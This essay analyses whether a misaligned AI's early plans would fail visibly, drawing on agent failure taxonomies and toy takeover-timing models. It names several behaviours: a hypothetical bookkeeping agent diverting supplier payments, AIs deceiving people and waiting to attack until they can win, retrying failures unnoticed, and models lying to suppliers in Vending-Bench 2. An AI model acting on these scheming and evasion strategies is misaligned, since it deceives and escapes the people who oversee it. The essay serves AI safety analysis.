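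In the third experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-Max, a different model from the Qwen system in the main test, a false note saying it couldn't contact anyone about a problem. In fact, it was allowed to ask questions but not make commitments. The researchers kept the note, reworded it or corrected it, and ran each version 60 times. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 runs with the false note, 8 with the reworded one and 60 with the corrected one. It never tried to contact anyone in 360 runs where a real rule forbade it, so the correction didn't simply make it bolder.

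The researchers also tried putting the note before the records instead of after them, along with an instruction to wait for a receipt. A later message said that the receipt had arrived and the wait was over. The table shows how many of 60 runs led to an inquiry.

| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| False note kept | 5 | 51 |
| Note corrected | 60 | 60 |

This is almost the opposite of the cube example, because either change alone nearly fixes the problem. Correcting the note adds 55 inquiries, changing the arrangement adds 46, and doing both adds only 55. The Shapley shares are (55 + 9)/2 = 32 for the correction and (46 + 0)/2 = 23 for the arrangement. Someone who tested only the correction would have blamed the false note for the whole failure. The second arrangement also combines two changes, a new order and a message that ends the wait, so its share could be divided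 further.

### What failure labels describe

Researchers have devised several sets of labels for agent failures, and most describe the error visible in the log, not its cause. Suppose the invented cube seller could see the cost and had instructions never to sell at a loss, but gave a cube away because a customer begged. Most of these labels would describe the broken instruction, not the begging that led to it.

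MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, has 14 labels in three groups, covering system design, communication, and checking results. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes labels such as losing the conversation history, not asking for clarification, and acting against one's own reasoning. The giveaway would probably count as disobeying the task specification, as would a sale by an agent that had misunderstood its instructions.

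In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues sort failures into those of planning and action, monitoring, and evaluating outcomes, and link each type to skills such as keeping track of the situation and following policy. They applied the scheme to about 10,000 runs by seven models. It would presumably classify the giveaway as a weakness in following policy. AgentRx, described by Deng and colleagues, checks the log of a failed run for violated constraints, then identifies the critical step and assigns it a category of root cause. It could therefore detect that the sale broke a rule, but that would not show whether the agent was being kind or careless.

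DeFA, Deng and colleagues' own method, assigns labels using categories such as hallucination and faulty tool use from Who&When Pro, an existing collection of failed runs. The ten labels in *Diagnosing with Insights* come closer to separating causes because they distinguish between essential information missing from the input and relevant information the agent overlooked. They don't include agreeableness either, so the giveaway would probably count as not following instructions.

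"Root cause" can also refer to a problem in the software that agents run on. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults in this software. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the program relies on (21.9%). Programmers can fix these causes, which are unrelated to the model's knowledge or agreeableness.

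The schemes also differ in how many labels a failure can have. *OptionWorld* allows one main problem, while MAST allows several. When Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed computer outages, failed runs averaged 2.6 labels for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. In GPT-OSS-120B's runs, a small early reasoning error often led the agent away from its task, which caused more errors.

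Some of MAST's failure labels are also common in successful runs. The label for repeating steps, for example, applied to more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. An agent may have good reason to repeat a step, such as checking the same reading twice while a computer recovers.

How well judges agree on labels depends on the question. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two judges agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *OptionWorld*, pairs of AI reviewers agreed in 99.1% of 792 cases on whether an assistant had recognised a problem (kappa 0.97). They agreed in 92.0% of cases on whether an action was appropriate, which takes more judgement (kappa 0.83). Two AI reviewers may share the same mistakes, and these figures don't cover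 the labels for the main problem.

People also need practice before they agree. When two of Shah and colleagues' annotators first judged which software projects counted as agent software, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.32. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. Judging why an agent gave away a cube is surely harder than judging whether a project is agent software.

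AI judges are much worse at naming the kind of error. DeFA named it correctly less than half the time, and three simpler methods did so 24 to 28% of the time on the same logs. *Diagnosing with Insights* found that the best plain AI judge, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15% of the time. The judges' first answers can also be unstable. When Raj and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to reconsider its diagnoses of 50 long runs, its score rose from 0.356 to 0.569. Telling it to search for new evidence did no better. Asking Claude Opus 4.8 to reconsider hardly helped.

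Many of these tests make diagnosis easier than it would be in a shop, because researchers planted the errors. *Diagnosing with Insights* took successful runs and inserted a failure into each, so the right answer was known. Who&When Pro also contains planted errors, and DeFA found the decisive step in most of the runs there. On an older collection, where people had labelled failures that occurred naturally, DeFA found the step in only 49 to 53% of runs. The two collections differ in other ways too, but a planted error gives the judge a single error to find, and a failure like Luna's may not have a single cause.

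## What each cause means for the argument that early plans would fail

Even if we knew exactly what caused Claudius's discounts or Luna's delay, we would not know whether a misaligned AI would fail in the same way. It might not have the same weakness, and the weakness might shrink as models improve. The visible-failure argument therefore depends on a weakness that a misaligned AI would share and that will last.

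An invented case can illustrate the causes. A chain of garden centres uses an agent to keep its books. During training, the agent picked up an unintended aim of building up money under its own control, and it now plans to divert small sums from supplier payments. The owner's sister has always read the bank statements every Friday, but nobody has ever written this down.

### Missing facts

The agent doesn't know about the sister and couldn't deduce her habits from general principles. A clever agent might guess that somebody reads the statements, but not who, when or how carefully. A misaligned AI would therefore share this weakness, and greater intelligence alone would not remove it. The owner can also deliberately keep the agent ignorant by changing who checks the statements and never mentioning it in an email the agent can read.

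But an agent that knows what it lacks doesn't have to act on a guess. It could wait, because it handles the accounts every day and might eventually see a message from the sister questioning a payment. It could also ask who should receive copies of the monthly accounts, which nobody would find odd. Claudius didn't look for the information it lacked about its metal cubes, but more capable models should do so more often.

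Waiting and asking don't help with gaps that the agent doesn't suspect. If it believes that the bank's software is the only check on payments, it has no reason to ask whether people check them too. The onion agents seem to have had this problem, since nothing about the deal prompted them to look for a law against it. The visible-failure argument therefore depends mostly on unsuspected gaps, so it is partly a claim about how well AI systems judge the limits of their own knowledge.

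Missing facts are also more likely to spoil a plan that relies on people or physical objects than one that stays inside computer systems the agent already uses. Claudius could not see the staff fridge. An agent working inside a company's systems can see much more of what matters there, because it routinely works with the company's emails, code and payment rules.

A model's failure to use what it knows is a weaker obstacle to early plans, because models already recover much of that knowledge when they reason before answering. A more capable misaligned AI would presumably leave less of its knowledge unused.

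### The wish to please

Agreeableness cost Claudius money because its customers wanted things that were bad for the shop. The bookkeeping agent would not necessarily have this problem, because an agent that diverts money must be willing to act against what people want in at least some situations. In Vending-Bench 2, later Claude models withheld refunds and lied to suppliers when told to do whatever it takes, so a model from the same company as Claudius can be far from agreeable.

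Still, an agent can have both an unintended aim and a habit of pleasing people, since the same training shapes both. If the owner asks whether anything in the accounts looks odd, an agent with a strong habit of giving people what they ask for might mention the diverted payments. If she says she likes all the money to go to registered suppliers, the agent might agree and stop diverting money. Its plan would then fail for much the same reason as Claudius's attempts to make a profit.

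Relying on this would be unwise. Developers have commercial reasons to remove the habit, because a shop agent that can't refuse requests loses money, and the experiment with drug names suggests that a little extra training can reduce it considerably. Agreeableness can also help a harmful plan along. If a dishonest manager asked the bookkeeping agent to hide some payments, its agreeableness would make it more likely to comply.

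### Memory and reasoning

Memory limits could hinder a misaligned AI more than they hinder a shopkeeper. To divert money over six months, the bookkeeping agent has to remember which payments it changed and what it told people about them. If its context window empties every night, it has to keep notes, and the owner may read them. It could avoid keeping notes by working out the plan again every morning, since the unintended aim is in its weights. But then it wouldn't know what it had done the day before, and might give two people different explanations for the same payment.

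Developers are trying to remove these limits because forgetting causes problems in honest work too. A memory system that stopped Mona from ordering napkins twice could also help a misaligned agent keep track of a plan. How much protection would remain depends on the memory's design. People could still inspect notes written in plain language, but an agent with a much longer context window would need fewer of them.

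A misaligned AI would also reason about as well as an aligned one of similar ability, so it would make similar errors over long tasks. Random errors might harm it more than they harm a shopkeeper, because a shopkeeper can apologise and reorder. An error that a model makes consistently would cause the same plan to fail every time, until the developer fixed the error for ordinary commercial reasons.

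Reasoning limits are shrinking quickly, at least on software tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that AI time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months.

Progress on less tidy work is harder to judge. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

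A secret plan resembles the open-ended task more than the software ones, because nobody gives the agent a way to test whether the plan is working. Weak reasoning might therefore spoil such plans for longer than the time horizons suggest. It is still a temporary obstacle, and the whole industry is trying to overcome it.

### A plan with twenty steps

Suppose a misaligned AI's plan has 20 steps, and a failure at any step ruins the plan. Each step has a 3% risk of failure from a missing fact, 3% from weak reasoning and 4% from agreeableness. The example omits memory limits for simplicity. The risks add up to 10% per step, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. The table shows how that probability changes as the weaknesses disappear.

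| Remaining weaknesses | Risk per step | Plan succeeds | Average number of failures before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10% | 12% | 7.2 |
| Missing facts and weak reasoning | 6% | 29% | 2.4 |
| Missing facts only | 3% | 54% | 0.8 |

For a success rate p, the last column is (1 − p)/p. It assumes that AIs with the same success rate keep trying one after another and that nobody reacts to the failures.

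Someone who had watched only agreeable AI shopkeepers might expect the result in the first row, with about seven warnings before a plan works. Removing agreeableness more than doubles the chance of success. When missing facts are the only weakness left, the plan is more likely than not to work on the first attempt, even though the AI knows no more about its surroundings than before.

Missing facts alone can still make a long plan fail. If each step has a 3% chance of failing, a 60-step plan works only 16% of the time. An AI that understood this would prefer short plans, or plans in surroundings it knew well.

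The AI could also reduce the risk by checking facts first. Suppose a look-up before each step removes the 3% risk but carries a 0.5% chance that somebody notices and stops the plan. With the other weaknesses gone, the AI succeeds about 90% of the time (0.995^20), compared with 54% if it guesses. If people noticed 3% of the look-ups, checking would gain it nothing. A knowledge gap therefore protects people better when they closely watch what an agent tries to find out.

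The example also treats every failed step as the end of the plan, but many failures would go unnoticed. An agent might try to open a folder, find that it has no permission, and look elsewhere. Suppose that people notice only one failed step in five, and that after the others the AI can try again with the same odds. Even with all three weaknesses, it then gets through each step unnoticed with probability 0.90/(0.90 + 0.02), or about 98%, and completes the plan 64% of the time instead of 12%. Retrying would help less if the AI lacked a fact that the failure didn't reveal.

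All these percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

### The first AI to try

An optimist can accept all this and reply that the average plan doesn't matter, because the first attempt will probably be bad. The blogger titotal calls this the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", after a player in a staged video of the online game World of Warcraft. While his team is carefully planning an attack, he charges in alone, and the whole team dies. If many AIs were plotting, the most overconfident one would tend to attack first and alert everybody to the others.

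This is the optimist's best reply because it works whatever makes the AI overconfident, whether a missing local fact, bad reasoning or the loss of an important note. The argument holds even if intelligence is useful without local knowledge, as long as some AI badly overrates its chances.

titotal expects such AIs to exist because intelligence doesn't reliably prevent foolish beliefs in people. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered evolution by natural selection at the same time as Darwin, believed in ghosts. A plotting AI would also be under pressure to act, since people might discover it or a rival AI might get there first.

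In a toy model of the argument, a thousand misaligned AIs begin preparing at the same moment, and each needs 10 years to have an 80% chance of defeating humanity. None of them knows how long it needs. Each makes its own guess, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, and attacks when that time is up.

Most of the guesses are sensible, with about two-thirds between 8 and 12 years, but the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest guess. Among 1,000 guesses, the lowest is most likely to be about 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, which is 10 − 3.1 × 2 = 3.8 years. The first attacker has therefore done less than 40% of the necessary preparation.

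Fewer AIs make the first attack less premature. In titotal's simulation with 10 AIs, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years. It was still almost never late enough, because all ten guesses would have to be at least 10 years, a probability of 0.5^10, or 0.1%. With three AIs, the first attack is fully prepared 12.5% of the time. titotal judged an attack at least four years early to be about equally likely, but under the model's assumptions the probability is only about 7%.

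In another version, new AIs appear over five years. The preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their guesses falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The earlier AIs are worse at planning and also have a head start.

titotal did find a version in which the AIs win. It spreads the releases over 50 years, while the preparation needed falls from 100 years to one and the standard deviation from ten years to 0.1. If the fall is steady, an AI released in year 25 needs about 50 years. Even if it underestimates this by 15 years, it won't attack until about year 60. The AIs released in year 50 need only a year, so they act before it does, and with accurate estimates. When titotal lowered the starting figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

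The principle therefore fails if AIs improve fast enough to overtake the overconfident ones. It would also fail if a single AI went from harmless to unstoppable before any other could act, which titotal considers extremely unlikely.

### Copies that make the same mistake

The toy model treats the AIs' guesses as independent and correct on average. Real AI agents' guesses are less independent, because a few companies make most of the leading models and thousands of agents can be copies of the same model, as Claudius and Seymour Cash were. If copies all lack the same fact, their guesses will be wrong in the same direction.

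Suppose each guess keeps its standard deviation of 2 years, but 90% of the variance comes from an error that all the AIs share. The part that differs between AIs then has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 years. The lowest of 1,000 guesses will typically be only about two years below their shared average.

The first attack is now fully prepared only if the shared error makes the AIs overestimate the time they need by about two years, which happens about 14% of the time. With independent guesses, the probability was practically zero. A thousand near-copies are about as likely to produce an early failure as three independent AIs.

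The direction of the shared error matters too. If none of the copies know about an obstacle, such as a sister who reads bank statements, they will all be overconfident and may attack early and at about the same time, which would be hard for people to overlook. If none of them know about something that would make an attack easier, they will all wait longer than necessary, and no copy will expose the others by acting recklessly.

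It is unclear how similar real AIs would be. Copies of one model can behave differently when they have different instructions and histories, and the same model often had both good and disastrous runs in the first Vending-Bench. Rival companies' models presumably differ more. There may be more than three independent chances of an early failure, but there would be far fewer chances than running agents.

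The guesses don't have to be correct on average either. Cautious AIs might prepare for longer than they think they need, but this helps them less than one might expect if their errors are independent. If they prepared for 14 years on average, with the same standard deviation of 2, the first of a thousand would still attack after about 7.5 years. titotal adds that some AIs might gamble on a tiny chance of success, especially if they expected a newer model to replace them.

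### An AI that waits until it can win

A more serious objection is that a capable AI might not act on such a poor estimate. Taking power, deceiving people and judging whether an attempt would succeed are different abilities. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before becoming good at taking power, they will stay quiet until they are likely to win. The first serious attempt would then probably succeed, even if all three abilities had improved gradually.

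A mutiny can work this way. Sailors who want to overthrow the captain keep quiet until enough of the crew have joined them. The captain may see no failed attempts before the mutiny, even though discontent has been growing for months.

People who deceive others do get caught, usually over smaller things than a mutiny. Sailors planning a mutiny might steal from the ship's stores, and one of them might boast about the plan when drunk. Similarly, an AI that would never risk an open bid for power might still embezzle money or hide a mistake, since it could expect to get away with it. There may therefore be many small warnings and no failed takeover, which would be enough for the visible-failure argument only if people took the warnings seriously.

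The agents described so far give mixed evidence on how well AIs judge their chances. The one that wrote to the FBI assumed too soon that its goods had arrived and then became far too pessimistic about its business, while Claude Fable 5.2 saw traps in ordinary events. An AI that suspicious might run a shop badly, but it would be unlikely to rush into a plan recklessly. But a habit of suspecting tests doesn't make its other judgements accurate, and a different model might be reckless.

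### Whether people would respond

Even a visible failure helps only if people respond to it in time. titotal expects that they will, and points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for two decades, and that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power. titotal concedes that a single laughable attempt might make people complacent, but argues that a series of increasingly competent ones would be hard to ignore.

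Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 as an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the response to warning signs so far as "a collective shrug". AIs have lied to their creators and tried to escape in laboratory tests. People once thought the world would take notice of such behavior, but the results were easy to dismiss as rare or contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly more competent attempt to seem like old news.

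They also argue that a clumsy failure will come from a weak AI, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If terrorists tricked an AI into helping them make a biological weapon, its developer could say that the AI was too stupid to see through the trick and that the solution was a smarter AI.

The same thing could happen at the garden centres. Suppose the sister notices a payment to an unfamiliar account. The owner assumes that the agent made a clerical error because it lacked information, so she gives it a complete list of suppliers and a description of how the business checks its payments. The owner has acted promptly but got the cause wrong, so the agent now has the information it lacked but still has its unintended aim.

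Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and change the design. They say AI companies mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. The one-change tests can help find the cause when an agent forgets its orders, but they work less well if the agent has a reason to behave differently during a test.

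People have responded badly to much larger shocks. Yudkowsky and Soares note that research to make viruses more dangerous continued largely unhindered after COVID-19, although experts couldn't rule out that the pandemic had started in a laboratory. After the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to remove. They conclude that a shock is most useful to people who have a response ready.

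Events in 2026 are some evidence against the view that people would shrug off early failures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. The incidents and faster progress also persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon.

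These responses were voluntary, and companies can reverse them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer commits the company to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

The people best placed to notice failures also miss some of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment, mentions that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap, which nobody was trying to hide, in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

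### How long limited ability can reassure

Anthropic's assessment of its models relies partly on an idea close to the visible-failure argument, that a misaligned model probably could not do great harm unnoticed. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The company also considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. If one did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

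Three METR researchers examined this part of the assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

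The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of the conclusions.

The review offers some support for the prediction that a misaligned AI's plans would fail if it tried them now. It doesn't support the usual explanation, that the AI would be missing facts, because limited capability also includes weak reasoning and poor planning. If the models fail because they reason poorly, the reassurance will last only until they reason better. A lack of local facts could protect people for longer, but the review doesn't separate the two causes.

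METR had already based a judgement partly on models' limited capabilities in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage (METR, 2025). By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a margin of safety could disappear. Suppose a dangerous plan requires an AI to handle tasks ten times as long as it can manage now. If time horizons keep doubling every three and a half months, that margin lasts just under a year. If the tasks are only three times as long, it lasts between five and six months.

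This is only an illustration, because time horizons don't measure how well an AI can carry out a secret plan. Covert abilities might develop more slowly, or they might improve suddenly. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

Nobody knows how large the real margin is, and the tests are getting worse at measuring it. METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities even with its hardest tasks, and in November Kinniment and colleagues warned that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

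In the same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already. If AI speeds up AI research, the time horizons could grow faster than they have so far, and both margins in the calculation would be too generous. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.
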